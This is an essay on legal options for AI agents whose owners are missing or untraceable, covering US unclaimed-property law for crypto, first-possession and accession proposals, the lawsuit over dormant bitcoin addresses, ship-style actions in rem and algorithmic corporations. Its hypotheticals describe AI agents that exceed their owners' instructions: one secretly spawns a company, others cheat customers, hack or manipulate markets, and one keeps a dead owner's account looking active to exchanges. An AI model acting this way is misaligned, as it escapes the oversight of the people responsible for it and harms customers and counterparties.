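An agent whose owner has disappeared may still have money at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange has an office, a licence and a record of who opened the account, so it is an obvious party to hold responsible. American unclaimed-property laws already require banks and insurers to hand over forgotten accounts and unpaid claims to the state. On this view, an exchange should do the same with an ownerless agent's account.

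Bona vacantia makes the state the owner, whereas under most unclaimed-property laws the state only looks after the property. *Who Stole My Bitcoin?!* (Arntsen, 2021) describes the state as a custodian "until the true owner reemerges", but also accuses states of trying to snatch their citizens' bitcoins.

### How an account reaches the state

Every state has an unclaimed-property law, and most have adopted some version of a model statute. The latest model is the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016). It defines a *holder* as a person obliged to hold property for its owner or pay it to them, such as an exchange that holds a customer's bitcoin. The *apparent owner* is the person named as owner in the holder's records.

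The law presumes that property is abandoned if its apparent owner shows no interest in it during the *dormancy period*, which is three years for most kinds of property. The holder must report abandoned property to the state every year. Between 60 and 180 days before the report, the holder must mail the apparent owner a notice if it has a usable address and the property is worth at least $50. If nobody responds, the holder reports the property and hands it over to the state, even if the owner never asked for it. A state official called the administrator then tries to contact the owner and adds the owner's name to a public database. The owner or the owner's heirs can claim the property from the state at any time.

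Legal title stays with the owner throughout. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2335 (Valencia)* (2026), an analysis of a recent bill, confirms that California also takes custody without ownership. However, the distinction means little if nobody can identify the owner, and the Uniform Law Commission acknowledges that such money in effect becomes the state's. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, took in over $600 million of unclaimed property in 2014, and much of it came without a name or a usable address. Money from an agent's account opened under an invented name would probably also become the state's in effect.

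### Tokens or cash

The 2016 act defines property to include virtual currency but has no special rules for it. Alston & Bird's *What's UP with Recent Unclaimed Property Digital Assets Legislation?* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that the act sets no separate dormancy period for virtual currency and does not explain how a holder should deliver it. The act's general three-year dormancy period presumably applies.

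States have filled the gap in different ways. Some, such as Indiana, at first seemed to want holders to sell the tokens and hand over cash. That is simple for the state, but the owner loses any later rise in the price. Delaware's statute expressly prevents the owner from recovering such a gain from the holder or the state. Newer laws generally require a transfer *in kind*, meaning the state receives the tokens themselves.

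California adopted this approach in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 822* (2025) reproduces its text. The three-year period starts when a letter or electronic message to the owner comes back undelivered. If the company does not send such messages or cannot track whether they fail, the period starts at the owner's last activity. The company must warn the owner between six and twelve months before the account becomes reportable. It then transfers the exact type and amount of crypto to a custodian chosen by the Controller, the state's chief financial officer. The Controller must convert the tokens into ordinary money 18 to 20 months after the company files its report. Owners receive the tokens if they claim before the conversion and the proceeds if they claim after it.

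Suppose a trader in Fresno opens an exchange account for an agent, puts $80,000 of ether in it and dies in January 2027. The agent stops when its server contract runs out, and in March an email from the exchange bounces. If nobody touches the account, the three-year dormancy period ends in March 2030. The exchange reports the account that autumn and transfers the ether to the state soon afterwards, and the state sells it around the middle of 2032. By then the heirs have had more than five years to claim the ether itself, and they can still claim the proceeds.

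Several more states changed their unclaimed-property laws in 2026. Alston & Bird lists new laws in Alabama, Utah, Virginia and Maine, all of which require transfer in kind unless the administrator orders a sale. Wipfli's *Major updates in unclaimed property compliance* adds Minnesota, which expressly included virtual currency in its law. The details still vary considerably. Utah Legislature's *Unclaimed Property Modifications* (2026) makes the state wait three years before it sells, while The Block's *Virginia to hold dormant crypto 'in-kind' for at least one year* reports that Virginia has a longer dormancy period but a shorter wait before sale.

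| Law | Dormancy period for crypto | What the holder delivers | When the state sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act (2016) | Three years, under the general rule | The property, with no special rule for crypto | It may sell three years after receiving the property |
| California | Three years | The tokens | It must sell 18 to 20 months after the holder's report |
| Utah | Three years | The tokens, unless the administrator orders a sale | It may sell three years after receiving the tokens and notifying the owner |
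| Virginia | Five years | The tokens, unless the administrator orders a sale | It must hold the tokens for at least a year |

California also considered a bill that would have used the interest on the proceeds of unclaimed crypto to buy more crypto for the state. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2335* (2026).

Transfer in kind works best for widely traded tokens. Alston & Bird warns that a state's custodian may be unable to accept smaller coins, and that selling a large amount of a smaller coin could distort its market. Agents often hold such coins, as Lobstar Wilde did. Utah bars holders from selling below the prevailing market price, but in a thin market the first few sales can lower that price.

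Britain has a voluntary scheme under Acts of 2008 and 2022. If a customer has not used an account for 15 years, the bank can transfer the balance to Reclaim Fund Ltd, a company owned by the Treasury. The fund keeps enough to repay customers who return and gives the rest to good causes. As in America, the customer's right to the money never expires. The 2022 Act extended the scheme to insurance, pensions, investments and shares, but not to cryptoassets, so a British exchange cannot use the scheme to hand over an agent's bitcoin.

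### Which state receives the money

A customer may live in one state and the exchange may be incorporated in another, so both states could claim the account. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Texas v New Jersey* (1965), where several states claimed the same small debts that the Sun Oil Company had never managed to pay. The Court based its rule on the holder's records, so that nobody would have to prove where each owner really lived. The state of the owner's last known address has the first claim. If the records show no address, the property goes to the state where the holder is incorporated, though another state can claim it later by proving that the owner's last address was there.

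These rules work well even when nobody can trace the owner. Suppose "J. Marsh" opened an account for an agent at an exchange incorporated in Delaware, and investigators can find no such person. If Marsh gave an address in Fresno, California can take custody, because the rules use the address in the exchange's records. Under California's law, even a code that identifies only the state is enough. If Marsh gave no address, the money goes to Delaware. Every exchange is incorporated somewhere, so these rules still give an answer, unlike the English tests for locating a token.

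A foreign address makes the question harder. If Marsh gave an address in Lisbon and Portugal had no comparable law, the 2016 act would let Delaware take the money. The Uniform Law Commission considers this a rational extension of the Supreme Court's ruling, but the Court did not decide the point. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, argues more broadly that the act gives states more power than federal law allows. The act also excludes property held and owed abroad that arose from a foreign transaction, so an agent's creator could avoid the system by using an offshore exchange from outside the United States.

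The holder does not have to find out whether the apparent owner is the real one. If an agent hired somebody to pass an exchange's identity check, as Hu and Fangting imagine, that person would be the apparent owner. The exchange would send them the notice and the state would list their name, so the only person with a plausible claim to the money might be someone who had never put any in. The real owner could still recover it, but would have to come forward and prove ownership.

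### Why the custodian is a good target

Unclaimed-property law places the duty on a company that can be found and must obey the law to stay in business. Under the 2016 act, the administrator has to prove only that the property exists, that the law presumes it abandoned, and that the state is entitled to custody. Nobody has to trace the agent's creator or prove that anyone abused a company or that the agent did anything wrong.

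The law also applies whether the owner has died, gone into hiding or forgotten the account. Unlike the Crown, an American state can take custody in all these cases, because the owner can always get the property back.

American states have a strong incentive to enforce the duty, and nearly all of them hire private auditors to search companies' records for unclaimed property. In England, the Treasury Solicitor waits for reports. The Uniform Law Commission notes that the American auditors usually keep 10 to 15 per cent of what they recover, and that Delaware paid one firm more than $200 million over ten years. Commission-based audits are controversial, and North Carolina has banned most of them because they may bias the auditors, but they ensure that someone is paid to look for dormant accounts.

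An exchange has little reason to resist handing over the money. If it does so in good faith after sending the required notices, it is not liable to the owner for the transfer, and the state must defend it against later claims. If it fails to hand over the money, it may owe interest and penalties.

### An agent that never looks dormant

The dormancy period runs only while the owner is inactive, but an agent can make an absent owner look active. California's law restarts the period whenever the owner carries out "an act of ownership interest", which includes buying or selling digital assets and logging in. Deposits and withdrawals count even if they recur automatically, as long as the owner authorised them beforehand. The Code of Virginia's *Intangible property held within a digital asset account* also counts buying, selling, depositing and withdrawing.

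If the Fresno trader had paid for the server ten years in advance, the agent might have gone on trading every morning with the dead trader's login. A state could argue that these trades do not count as owner activity, because the California and Virginia laws both refer to actions *by the owner*. But the exchange would see only valid credentials and regular trading, so it would have no reason to report the account unless somebody told it about the death.

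The 2016 act gives the state a better argument. It counts account activity "directed" by the apparent owner as a sign of interest, and under its official comments such signs must provide verifiable evidence that the owner is aware of the property. It accepts automatic deposits and withdrawals that the owner authorised at a bank or similar institution, but not the automatic reinvestment of dividends or interest. Reinvestment proves very little because it continues whether or not the owner is alive, and the same is true when an agent reinvests its trading profits.

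However, the act presumes that an owner's "agent or other representative" acts on the owner's behalf. The drafters presumably had lawyers and relatives in mind, and an AI agent is not a legal representative of anyone. An exchange that wanted to keep a profitable account could still rely on that wording until a court ruled otherwise.

An agent might also answer the warning notice. California lets a company offer the owner a way to respond by telephone or electronically, and a response from the presumed owner restarts the three-year period. If the exchange has no postal address for the customer, and the customer agreed to electronic notices, it can send the warning by email. An agent with access to the dead trader's inbox could read the email and click a link to respond, even if no one designed the agent to deceive the exchange.

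As a result, the law is most likely to apply to money held by agents that have stopped working. The state takes an idle agent's account after a few years, but an active agent can keep its account indefinitely, even if it regularly cheats customers.

A legislature could correct this by counting only actions that a verified human performs. For example, an exchange could require a yearly identity check for any account that trades mainly through software, and start the dormancy period if the customer did not complete it. California's law has no such requirement. The check would take a few minutes a year for owners who are happy to leave an agent running, and the exchange would learn of a missing owner within a year, far sooner than under the present rules.

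### A wallet without a holder

Unclaimed-property law applies only when someone other than the owner, called the holder, has the property. With self-custody there is usually no holder. A trader who kept the private key at home was both owner and custodian. If the agent generated its own key, as TEE_HEE did, only the agent controls the wallet, and it cannot be a holder because it is not a legal person.

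Utah's law makes this limit explicit by covering a digital asset only if it is in an account or wallet that the owner maintains "with a holder". A company that only rents out the agent's server would not normally be a holder, because it owes its customer computing time and has no obligation to deliver the tokens. California defines a holder more loosely, as someone in possession of another person's property, but a company that possesses a machine with a sealed key inside has no practical control over the wallet.

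Some wallet services divide a key between the company and the customer, so neither can move the money alone. Under California's law, a company with part of a key must try to obtain the rest within 60 days of finding that the assets are due to go to the state. If it cannot, it must keep the assets until it can transfer them. Utah requires a company without the necessary key to report the assets anyway and check every year whether it can deliver them.

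Officials would at least learn from such a report that the money exists, which they would not learn about most self-custody wallets, but the report would not give them the money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites an estimate that 3.8 million bitcoins are in inaccessible accounts. A duty to report those accounts would not recover the missing keys.

Stablecoins might be a partial exception, because the company that issues them may owe money to whoever owns them. The 2016 act covers property that a business holds, owes or has "issued". A state could argue that the issuer is the holder of a stablecoin in an agent's own wallet. If the issuer had no name or address for the owner, the issuer's home state would have the claim. The argument is untested, and an issuer could reply that it owes payment only to customers who have passed its identity checks. The state would also have to treat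 a wallet as dormant while the agent was still spending from it.

### Custody for the owner

When the state receives an agent's money, it holds the money for the missing owner, and the people the agent harmed have no automatic share. Suppose the Fresno trader's agent cheated a customer out of $50,000 before it stopped, and the state now has the $80,000 account. The customer does not own any of the ether. To recover the $50,000, the customer would normally have to win a judgment against the trader's estate and then find a way under state law to enforce it against property in the state's custody.

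A theft victim has a stronger claim. The 2016 act defines an owner as anyone with a legal, beneficial or equitable interest in the property. If the agent stole ten ether and the victim can trace them into the account, the victim may be an owner and could then claim them from the administrator. To get the tokens themselves back, the victim must act before the state sells them, because a buyer takes them free of the former owner's claims and the victim can then claim only the proceeds.

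The public database may help a victim who knows the account holder's name, but someone who knows only the agent's wallet address or social media name would have nothing to search for. Officials try to find owners but have no similar duty to look for creditors. States also benefit when nobody claims the money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the law as having two purposes, protecting owners and letting the state use unclaimed property, and California keeps any interest the money earns.

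A legislature could give victims time to claim the money before it became available for public spending. It might require the exchange to keep the agent's trading records and the administrator to publish the wallet addresses linked to each large account. A cheated customer could then recognise the address to which their money went. The owner would still be entitled to whatever was left.

Even with these changes, the law would give the administrator no power over the agent. Taking the account might stop a simple agent that used it to pay for its server, but only as a side effect and usually years too late. An exchange can freeze a suspicious account much sooner, though unclaimed-property law does not require it to. An agent that also had a self-custody wallet could keep operating with the money there, and the state would have no duty to find out what it was doing.

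## The view that whoever secures the agent should own it

A state that takes title to an agent's wallet may not be able to spend from it for years, if ever. Fagan, a law professor in Houston, argues instead that if nobody can trace an agent to an owner, the first person to get control of it should own it and be responsible for its taxes and conduct.

### An agent that pays no tax

The proposal replies to a 2023 Bloomberg column by the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it. Cowen observed that agents can create other agents without a human telling them to, and suggested that nobody owns the new agents.

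Suppose two programs prepare simple tax returns and only one has an owner. The owned program pays tax on its profits, so the other can charge less. If customers don't mind which they use, the untaxed program gradually takes the market, and human tax preparers lose work for the same reason. Every owner then has a motive to give up ownership. Fagan shares this worry but disputes that the offspring have no owner. Fagan also doubts that taxing the agent itself would help, because it could route its income through untraceable copies, just as a human could.

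### Parent and Orphan

For agents with a known maker, Fagan relies on *accession*, the rule that a new thing belongs to whoever owns the thing it is closely connected with. A calf belongs to the cow's owner, and interest on a deposit normally belongs to the deposit's owner.

Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., with a program called Orphan AI that searches a patent database for gaps between existing inventions and drafts new patents to link them. Parent has told it to make a profit. Orphan AI finds several linking inventions that nobody has filed patents for. Without Parent's knowledge, it creates a second program to exploit them, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc. and earns large profits from medical diagnostic software. Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that the law allows a company with no people in it.

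By Cowen's reasoning, nobody owns the new venture, but under accession it belongs to Parent, along with everything it earns. Fagan concedes that the traditional examples fit imperfectly, since a calf needs its mother while Orphan can run indefinitely without its maker. Fagan finds the analogy with mixed goods hardest to dismiss. In those cases, the finished product goes to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan did the work, but it couldn't have done any of it if Parent hadn't built it.

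David Hume, whom Fagan quotes, also said that separateness and independence can make one part of a compound object more important, which would favour Orphan. Fagan decides in favour of Parent on economic grounds. A company that expected to lose whatever its programs discovered would spend less on building them, and splitting the profits would also weaken its incentive to build them. Parent would also answer for harm that Orphan causes, if necessary under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

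For a trading agent, the rule about interest is probably a better guide than the one about mixed goods. If a trader gave an agent $80,000 and it made another $220,000, the gains came from the trader's money and would go to the trader's heirs. The rule is harder to apply to gifts. The tokens that strangers sent to Lobstar Wilde did not come from Nik Pash's money, though nobody would have sent them if Pash had not set up the agent.

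Accession can also apply across many generations of software. Fagan would let a company own a program that its software created a hundred years later, as long as the company still existed and somebody could trace the connection. On that view, the fourth generation of Spore.fun's agents belonged to the people who launched the first.

### A race for untraceable agents

Fagan describes several ways an agent can lose its connection to its owner. The owner may lose track of it, like a pet with no tag. An agent may create other agents that carry no sign of their origin, or a creator may deliberately hide behind an anonymous cryptocurrency address. In these cases Fagan would apply *first possession*, under which a thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. Settlers claimed land in Oklahoma this way, and hunters still acquire wild animals by capturing them. For an agent hosted in the cloud,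 the owner would be the first person to gain decrypted access to its code.

The classic case on capture is *Pierson v Post* (1805), a New York dispute over a fox that one man was hunting when another killed it. The majority favoured the man who killed it, while the dissent would have favoured the first pursuer. Crouch (2026) explains the majority's choice by saying that a clear rule reduces disputes and gives competitors more certainty. Fagan chooses decrypted access as the test for capture for a similar reason, that it is easy to verify, but allows that hot pursuit might be enough.

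If strangers can take lost agents, people might build fewer of them. Fagan answers that nobody expects to lose one. In Fagan's example, an agent worth 100 with a 10 per cent chance of loss has an expected value of 90. A creator who accounted for that risk would not build it at a cost of 91, but one who assumed no risk would. That assumption looks optimistic for someone who releases thousands of agents. If it is wrong, it matters mostly when the owner could have found the agent with some effort but a stranger took it first. When an agent is beyond recovery, its creator gets nothing from it whoever takes it.

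The rule works best against people who deliberately hide their ownership. Someone who renounced an agent in order to use it tax-free would risk losing it to a stranger, who could put it to other work. That risk is a direct answer to Cowen, because it gives owners a reason not to renounce their agents.

### Bees, banknotes and servers

Fagan uses exceptions to first possession to distinguish private servers from public clouds. Courts usually award bees, beavers and other animals with a fixed home to the owner of the land. By analogy, an agent confined to a company's own machines should belong to the company. Fagan imagines an employee who builds an AI on a start-up's server and leaves. Later the AI creates a second AI, and nobody knows where the second one came from. Since no outsider could reach the server, the second AI must have originated inside the firm, so the firm should own it.

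If the agent has moved to a cloud service such as Amazon's, Fagan compares it to an animal roaming freely, because Amazon did nothing to attract it beyond renting out computers, does not control it, and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Anyone may therefore compete to secure the agent and own it. Fagan makes an exception for a harmful agent that the host could easily isolate or delete.

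Under the server rule, whoever owns the machine running an agent like TEE_HEE would own the agent. The owner could unplug the machine but couldn't spend the agent's money, because the wallet's key is sealed inside.

Fagan also draws on the law of finding. A $20 bill on a restaurant floor is *lost* property, and the customer who picks it up can usually keep it. A wallet containing the bill is more likely *mislaid*, meaning its owner put it down and forgot it. The restaurant keeps the wallet for a time because the owner may remember and come back. Fagan classes an untraceable agent as lost, since its owner cannot retrace a path to it.

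The common law of lost property gives the finder less than the proposal needs. A finder normally gets a title that is good against everyone except the true owner, who can still demand the property back. Property counts as abandoned only if the owner meant to give it up. A trader who dies with an agent running has not meant to give it up, so the heirs could reclaim the agent from a captor who had spent a year improving it. Fagan expects courts to treat hard-to-trace agents like escaped wild animals, which their former owner loses if they stay at large too long. A legislature would still have to set the time limit.

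### Bounties instead of a public owner

Fagan opposes making the government the default owner. The government would control nothing until somebody secured the agent, and its claim would drive away competitors who might have secured it. Without rivals, the government would have little reason to hurry. The Crown's treatment of dissolved companies somewhat supports this, since it can take up to three years to decide whether to disclaim their property. Fagan accepts public ownership where the government would make the best use of an agent, for example to offer free tax filing.

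When an agent would cost more to capture than it is worth, governments or charities could pay a *bounty* to whoever takes control of it first. Fagan also recommends bounties for agents that hack, run phishing scams or manipulate markets while disguising themselves as ordinary traffic. In those cases, someone could collect the bounty by eliminating the agent instead of taking control of it. The government could also compete, and would keep the bounty if it won.

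Bounties also weaken Fagan's case against public ownership, because the state could own the money and still pay people to retrieve it. American states already pay their unclaimed-property auditors on commission. Under first possession, a hunter who secured a wallet holding $300,000 would keep all of it. With a 15 per cent commission, the hunter would earn $45,000, and $255,000 would remain for the agent's victims or a returning owner.

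If there were a bounty for catching untraceable agents, somebody could release one and then collect the bounty. Giving ownership to whoever secures an agent carries a similar risk even without a bounty. A founder who secretly kept the key could renounce an agent that was deep in debt, wait a few months and then claim it as its first finder. To prevent this, the law would have to attach the old debts to the agent, which would make the agent less attractive to honest finders too.

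### Why a finder might take only the money

A hunter would usually have to break into somebody else's computer account, which is generally a crime. Fagan acknowledges the federal statute against unauthorised access and the similar terms in cloud contracts, and replies that "these can be changed to permit capture of untraceable AI". They can, but the exemption would be difficult to write because it would have to protect people who broke in before anyone knew whether the agent had an owner, since the evidence is often inside the account. A court could instead license a hunter after a proper search for the owner. That would be safer, but it would slow down the race to capture the agent, which Fagan values mainly for its speed.

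Fagan expects specialists to decrypt agents and sell them to people who can use them, but specialists cannot break sound encryption. Basis Desk's *Dormant Bitcoin Wallets Move $14.7B Since 2018* (2026) mentions a program that guesses the private keys of old Bitcoin wallets, with estimated odds of success of 1 in 10^43. Hunters would have a better chance if they stole a password, exploited a software flaw or talked the agent out of its money, as a stranger did with Lobstar Wilde.

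Software also differs from a fox in that people can copy it. A hunter who decrypts an agent's code may have only one copy, while others keep running elsewhere. But once somebody moves the coins in the agent's wallet, nobody else can spend them. A hunter who gets the key will therefore be tempted to transfer the coins to a new wallet and leave the agent behind with all its liabilities. If the hunter is anonymous, a claimant still cannot find the owner. A statute could make title depend on registering under a real name and taking charge of the agent as well as the money, but a thief would take the coins without registering.

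Honest hunters would also be selective. Suppose an agent holds $50,000 and is likely to face claims of $200,000. Anyone who takes it over with its debts can expect to lose $150,000, plus the cost of capturing it. An agent that profits by cheating may be no more attractive, since a responsible owner would have to stop the cheating. First possession would find new owners for harmless, valuable agents and leave the dangerous ones to the bounty system, which someone else has to fund.

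### The claim to Satoshi's coins

The race to secure an agent also depends on telling an ownerless agent from one whose owner is quiet. Nobody is known to have claimed an AI agent by capture, but a group of anonymous claimants has sued for legal ownership of about 3.8 million dormant bitcoins. Their case is a test of how well a finder can judge from outside whether property still has an owner.

In the summer of 2025, somebody sent tiny payments to more than 39,000 Bitcoin addresses, each carrying a public note that Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, compares to the memo line on a cheque. The notes linked to the website of Salomon Brothers, an obscure consultancy that has acquired the name of the old Wall Street bank. The consultancy said there that the wallets seemed to be lost or abandoned, and that an unnamed client had taken "constructive possession" of them, a legal term for possession without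 physical control. According to National Law Review's *Salomon Brothers*, owners had at least 90 days to respond by making a transaction with their key or filling in a form.

In March 2026 the client sued in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. The claimants are an individual using the name Noah Doe and two unnamed Wyoming companies. Since May the defendants have been 39,069 Bitcoin addresses. Galaxy Research's *‘Salmon Brothers’ Client Sues to Claim Legal Ownership of Satoshi’s Coins* (2026) valued their contents at $293.5 billion and found that more than half of the addresses probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. The list also includes the proceeds of a theft from the exchange Mt. Gox and an address that nobody has ever had a key to.

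The claim rests on New York's lost-property statute. A person who finds something worth $20 or more must return it or hand it to the police within ten days. The police keep it for three months to three years, depending on its value, and the finder can take it if no owner appears. A finder of property worth less than $10 gets title after one year if they have made a reasonable effort to trace the owner. Noah Doe gave a Manhattan police station USB drives with lists of the addresses. He relies on an unnamed expert who valued each address at under $10 because nobody could be sure of recovering the coins. Galaxy Research put the median address at $3.86 million.

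The objections are strong. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) points out that abandonment usually requires an intention to give the property up, and silence may only mean that the owner is saving, has died or has lost the key. The claimants also never had the coins. They used an algorithm to pick addresses from a public ledger, and they admit they do not have the keys. American law has not settled what possession means for something intangible, a question Newman and Smith examine in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* for cryptoassets and data files, among other things. But reading an address that anyone can read is a very weak form of possession.

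No court has ruled on who owns the coins. Justice Kathy King heard only the claimants before letting them use pseudonyms and serve the defendants by blockchain message. In June the court paused the case until 14 July to consider a brief from Ian Cohen, a lawyer who opposes the claim. A pseudonymous wallet holder has since asked the court to dismiss the claim, and Basis Desk described that motion as still pending on 24 November 2026.

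Coins are still moving out of some of the claimed wallets. The claimants dropped 424 addresses that had shown activity. Protos' *BTC from 2011 moves after ‘Salomon Brothers’ repossession notice* reports that 4,000 bitcoins left one wallet on 23 October 2025, nearly two weeks after the deadline for responses. EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026) identifies another, still on the list of defendants, from which coins held since 2011 were spent on 16 November 2026. Basis Desk reports that coins have since moved from about 11 per cent of 92,076 addresses that had been idle for more than six years in 2018. A transaction shows only that somebody has the key, so heirs or thieves may have moved some of these coins. But a finder who had treated all these wallets as abandoned in 2018 would have been wrong about many of them.

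Fagan's rule would reject Noah Doe's claim because the claimants have no access to the coins, and winning would not give them access. Galaxy Research expects that they would use a judgment to tie up any of the coins that later reached an exchange. Requiring real control keeps out people who only file papers, but it does not protect a quiet owner from a skilled intruder who takes the agent.

The notices would work even less well for AI agents, because any transaction from a wallet counted as proof that its owner was still there. As with dormancy periods, a dead trader's agent would pass this test by trading, and a living owner who had paused an agent for a few years would fail it.

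## The view that the fund should answer in the agent's own name

The victim of an ownerless agent may know which wallet holds the agent's money and still have nobody to sue. Shipping law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting claimants sue the ship itself. Some scholars would let courts treat an agent's funds in much the same way, while others would give the agent a company that victims could sue. Both approaches are meant to pay victims from the agent's money without first working out who is to blame.

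### How a court arrests a ship

An *action in rem* is a lawsuit against a thing, whereas most lawsuits are *in personam*, meaning against a person. Suppose a cargo ship sinks a fishing boat off the English coast. The ship belongs to a foreign shell company with no other assets, so the boat's owner files a claim in London against the ship. When the ship next enters an English port, an officer called the Admiralty Marshal arrests it by having the court's warrant fixed to it. Anyone who then moves the ship is in contempt of court.

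Shipowners usually act quickly to end an arrest, because an idle ship loses money every day. They can free the ship by posting *security*, which may be cash, a bank guarantee or a liability insurer's written promise to pay the judgment. The claimant then recovers any award from the security instead of the ship. In an American federal court, the bond cannot exceed the smaller of twice the claim and the ship's value.

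If nobody posts security, the court can sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of earlier debts, and the court divides the price among the claimants in an established order. In England, the court normally pays the costs of the arrest and sale first. It then pays *maritime liens*, a small group of claims that includes collision damage, salvage and the crew's wages. Mortgages come after that, followed by other claims such as unpaid fuel bills.

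Suppose the ship sells for £5 million, and the arrest and sale cost £200,000. The crew receive £300,000 in wages and the owner of the fishing boat receives £2 million. That leaves £2.5 million for a bank that is owed £4 million, and nothing for the fuel supplier. The bank and the supplier can still sue the shipowner for the rest, but if the shipowner is a shell company, it will have nothing left to pay them.

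A maritime lien arises at the moment of the collision and stays with the ship when it changes hands, even if the buyer knew nothing about it. The shell company therefore cannot defeat the claim by selling the ship to another shell company.

### From ships to agents

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues apply this model to an AI that finds its own funding and pays its own server costs. In their example, the owner dies, the AI keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. They compare the AI to a ship, which can also do great damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. They propose giving such an agent a limited form of legal personhood, so that a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

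Suppose a dead trader's agent cheats a customer out of $50,000 and has $80,000 in its wallet. Under a law of this kind, the customer could sue the wallet, identified by its address. The court would publish a notice so that heirs, lenders and other victims could take part. If the customer proved the fraud and nobody else came forward, the court would award the customer $50,000 and hold the remaining $30,000 for the trader's heirs. Bona vacantia and unclaimed-property law determine who should hold the money, but this procedure would pay the victim first.

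The comparison with ships has some weaknesses. Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but an ownerless agent has nobody to post security or hire a lawyer, so most cases would go undefended. A court would have to check the evidence itself, or false claimants could empty the wallet.

A ship is also a single object, whereas an agent can run on several servers at once, so arresting its code on one may leave other copies trading. Seizing the money would work better, but an agent can move it to a new wallet in seconds. Leibo and colleagues recognise that the law needs a stable way to identify and reach an agent, which they call *addressability*. They suggest either registering agents with a trusted authority or giving them a cryptographic address. A wallet address identifies money but doesn't show which agent controls it or where else that agent has funds.

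American prosecutors already bring actions in rem against cryptocurrency. *United States v Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, filed in 2020, concerned coins that a hacker had stolen from the Silk Road, an online drug market. The hacker had agreed to surrender the coins, so the government controlled them before the court decided who had a right to them. The victim of an agent that keeps its own key would have to sue without such control over the money.

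### Whether the thing becomes a person

An action in rem lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, and its ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property, including people who never appeared in court. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that such an action does not turn the property into a person. One of their examples is *United States v 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), whose title names the wine as the defendant. Nobody thought the casks had rights or had done anything wrong, and the court was deciding who could have them.

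They are right about how such actions work, but this mostly weakens the case for calling the agent a person and leaves intact the case for letting victims claim the money. If a ruling can bind an unknown heir's interest in a wallet, the court does not need to decide whether the agent is a person. A legislature that has banned AI personhood, as several American states have, could presumably still allow the claim.

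However, a court also needs a reason to make the fund pay. In England, for most claims against a ship other than maritime liens, the claimant must identify someone who would be personally liable and who owned, chartered or controlled the ship when the claim arose. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1997), the House of Lords went further and treated an action in rem as an action against the ship's owners. This approach doesn't help much when an agent has no owner, or when its owner has died and was not careless.

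American courts have been more willing to treat the ship as the wrongdoer. In *United States v Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent. A legislature could similarly give victims a lien on an AI agent's funds, even if no human was at fault. Without such a rule, a victim could bring an action in rem against the funds but might have no valid claim.

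The choice between a thing and a person also affects what happens to the money left over. If the wallet is only a thing, the $30,000 in the example still belongs to the heirs, but an agent that is a full legal person might own the money itself and could go on trading with it. Such an agent could also sue, which a ship cannot do. An agent like Lobstar Wilde, for example, might go to court to recover tokens it had given away by mistake.

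Leibo and colleagues avoid this all-or-nothing choice by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate. An agent could be open to sanctions without having the right to vote, for example, and presumably open to lawsuits without having the right to own property. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes in a paper discussed below, suggest that agents could sue as well as be sued, but only if they held assets that a court could seize. For an ownerless agent, I think it is better to allow lawsuits against the agent without giving it property rights, because victims need a way to claim the money and there is no need for the agent to own it.

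### A company for the agent to run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company called an *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation. It would combine a company's legal personhood with a security system that connects the actions of many AI programs to one company. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they describe it as owned by humans and run by AIs. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who ultimately owned it, and a public record would show any later change of ownership.

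The proposal is meant to solve two identification problems. *Thin identity* connects an agent's actions to a human or company behind it, such as its user, developer or cloud provider. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. *Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents from one another by the goals they pursue. The proposal includes both because the human behind an agent may be badly placed to prevent the harm. Its analogy is a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law does not necessarily hold Walmart's shareholders liable, and it can punish the employee, who was best placed to avoid the act.

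Thick identity is hard to establish because software has no fixed body. Suppose an agent hires a cheaper model to write advertisements, makes two copies of itself to answer customers, and shuts all three down after a fraudulent sale. The victim could not say which program was responsible, and punishing the agent that is still running might punish the wrong one. With an A-corp, the victim would not have to know, because all of the programs would have acted for one company, which would have to pay.

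The government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key, which an agent would use to prove that it acted for the company and to deal with the company's assets. The authors expect the agent holding the key to share it sparingly, because a badly behaved helper could cost the company money. The underlying idea, which they call the *resource constraint thesis*, is that an agent needs computing and other resources to pursue any goal, so a court that can take those resources can influence the agent.

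Over time, A-corps whose agents work against each other should run out of money, and the survivors should be those whose agents share a stable goal. But that goal may still be dishonest. If an A-corp gains $10,000 from each of ten frauds and only one victim sues successfully, it pays back $10,000 and keeps $90,000, minus its legal costs. This process would favour honest A-corps only if victims or regulators caught enough of the dishonest ones.

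If a government revoked its key, anyone who checked would know not to deal with the agent. But if the company's tokens were in an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, anyone with the wallet's private key could still move them. A court can reach an A-corp's assets only if the company keeps them with a bank, exchange or other service that will obey the court, or in a wallet that cannot make payments without the government's key.

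### When the human owner is missing

An A-corp would handle an owner's death fairly well. If the dead trader's agent had traded through one, the company would still exist and its shares would pass to the heirs. A cheated customer could sue the company without tracing the heirs, and could take its assets if they were within reach. The public record, even if out of date, would also give the customer a name to start with.

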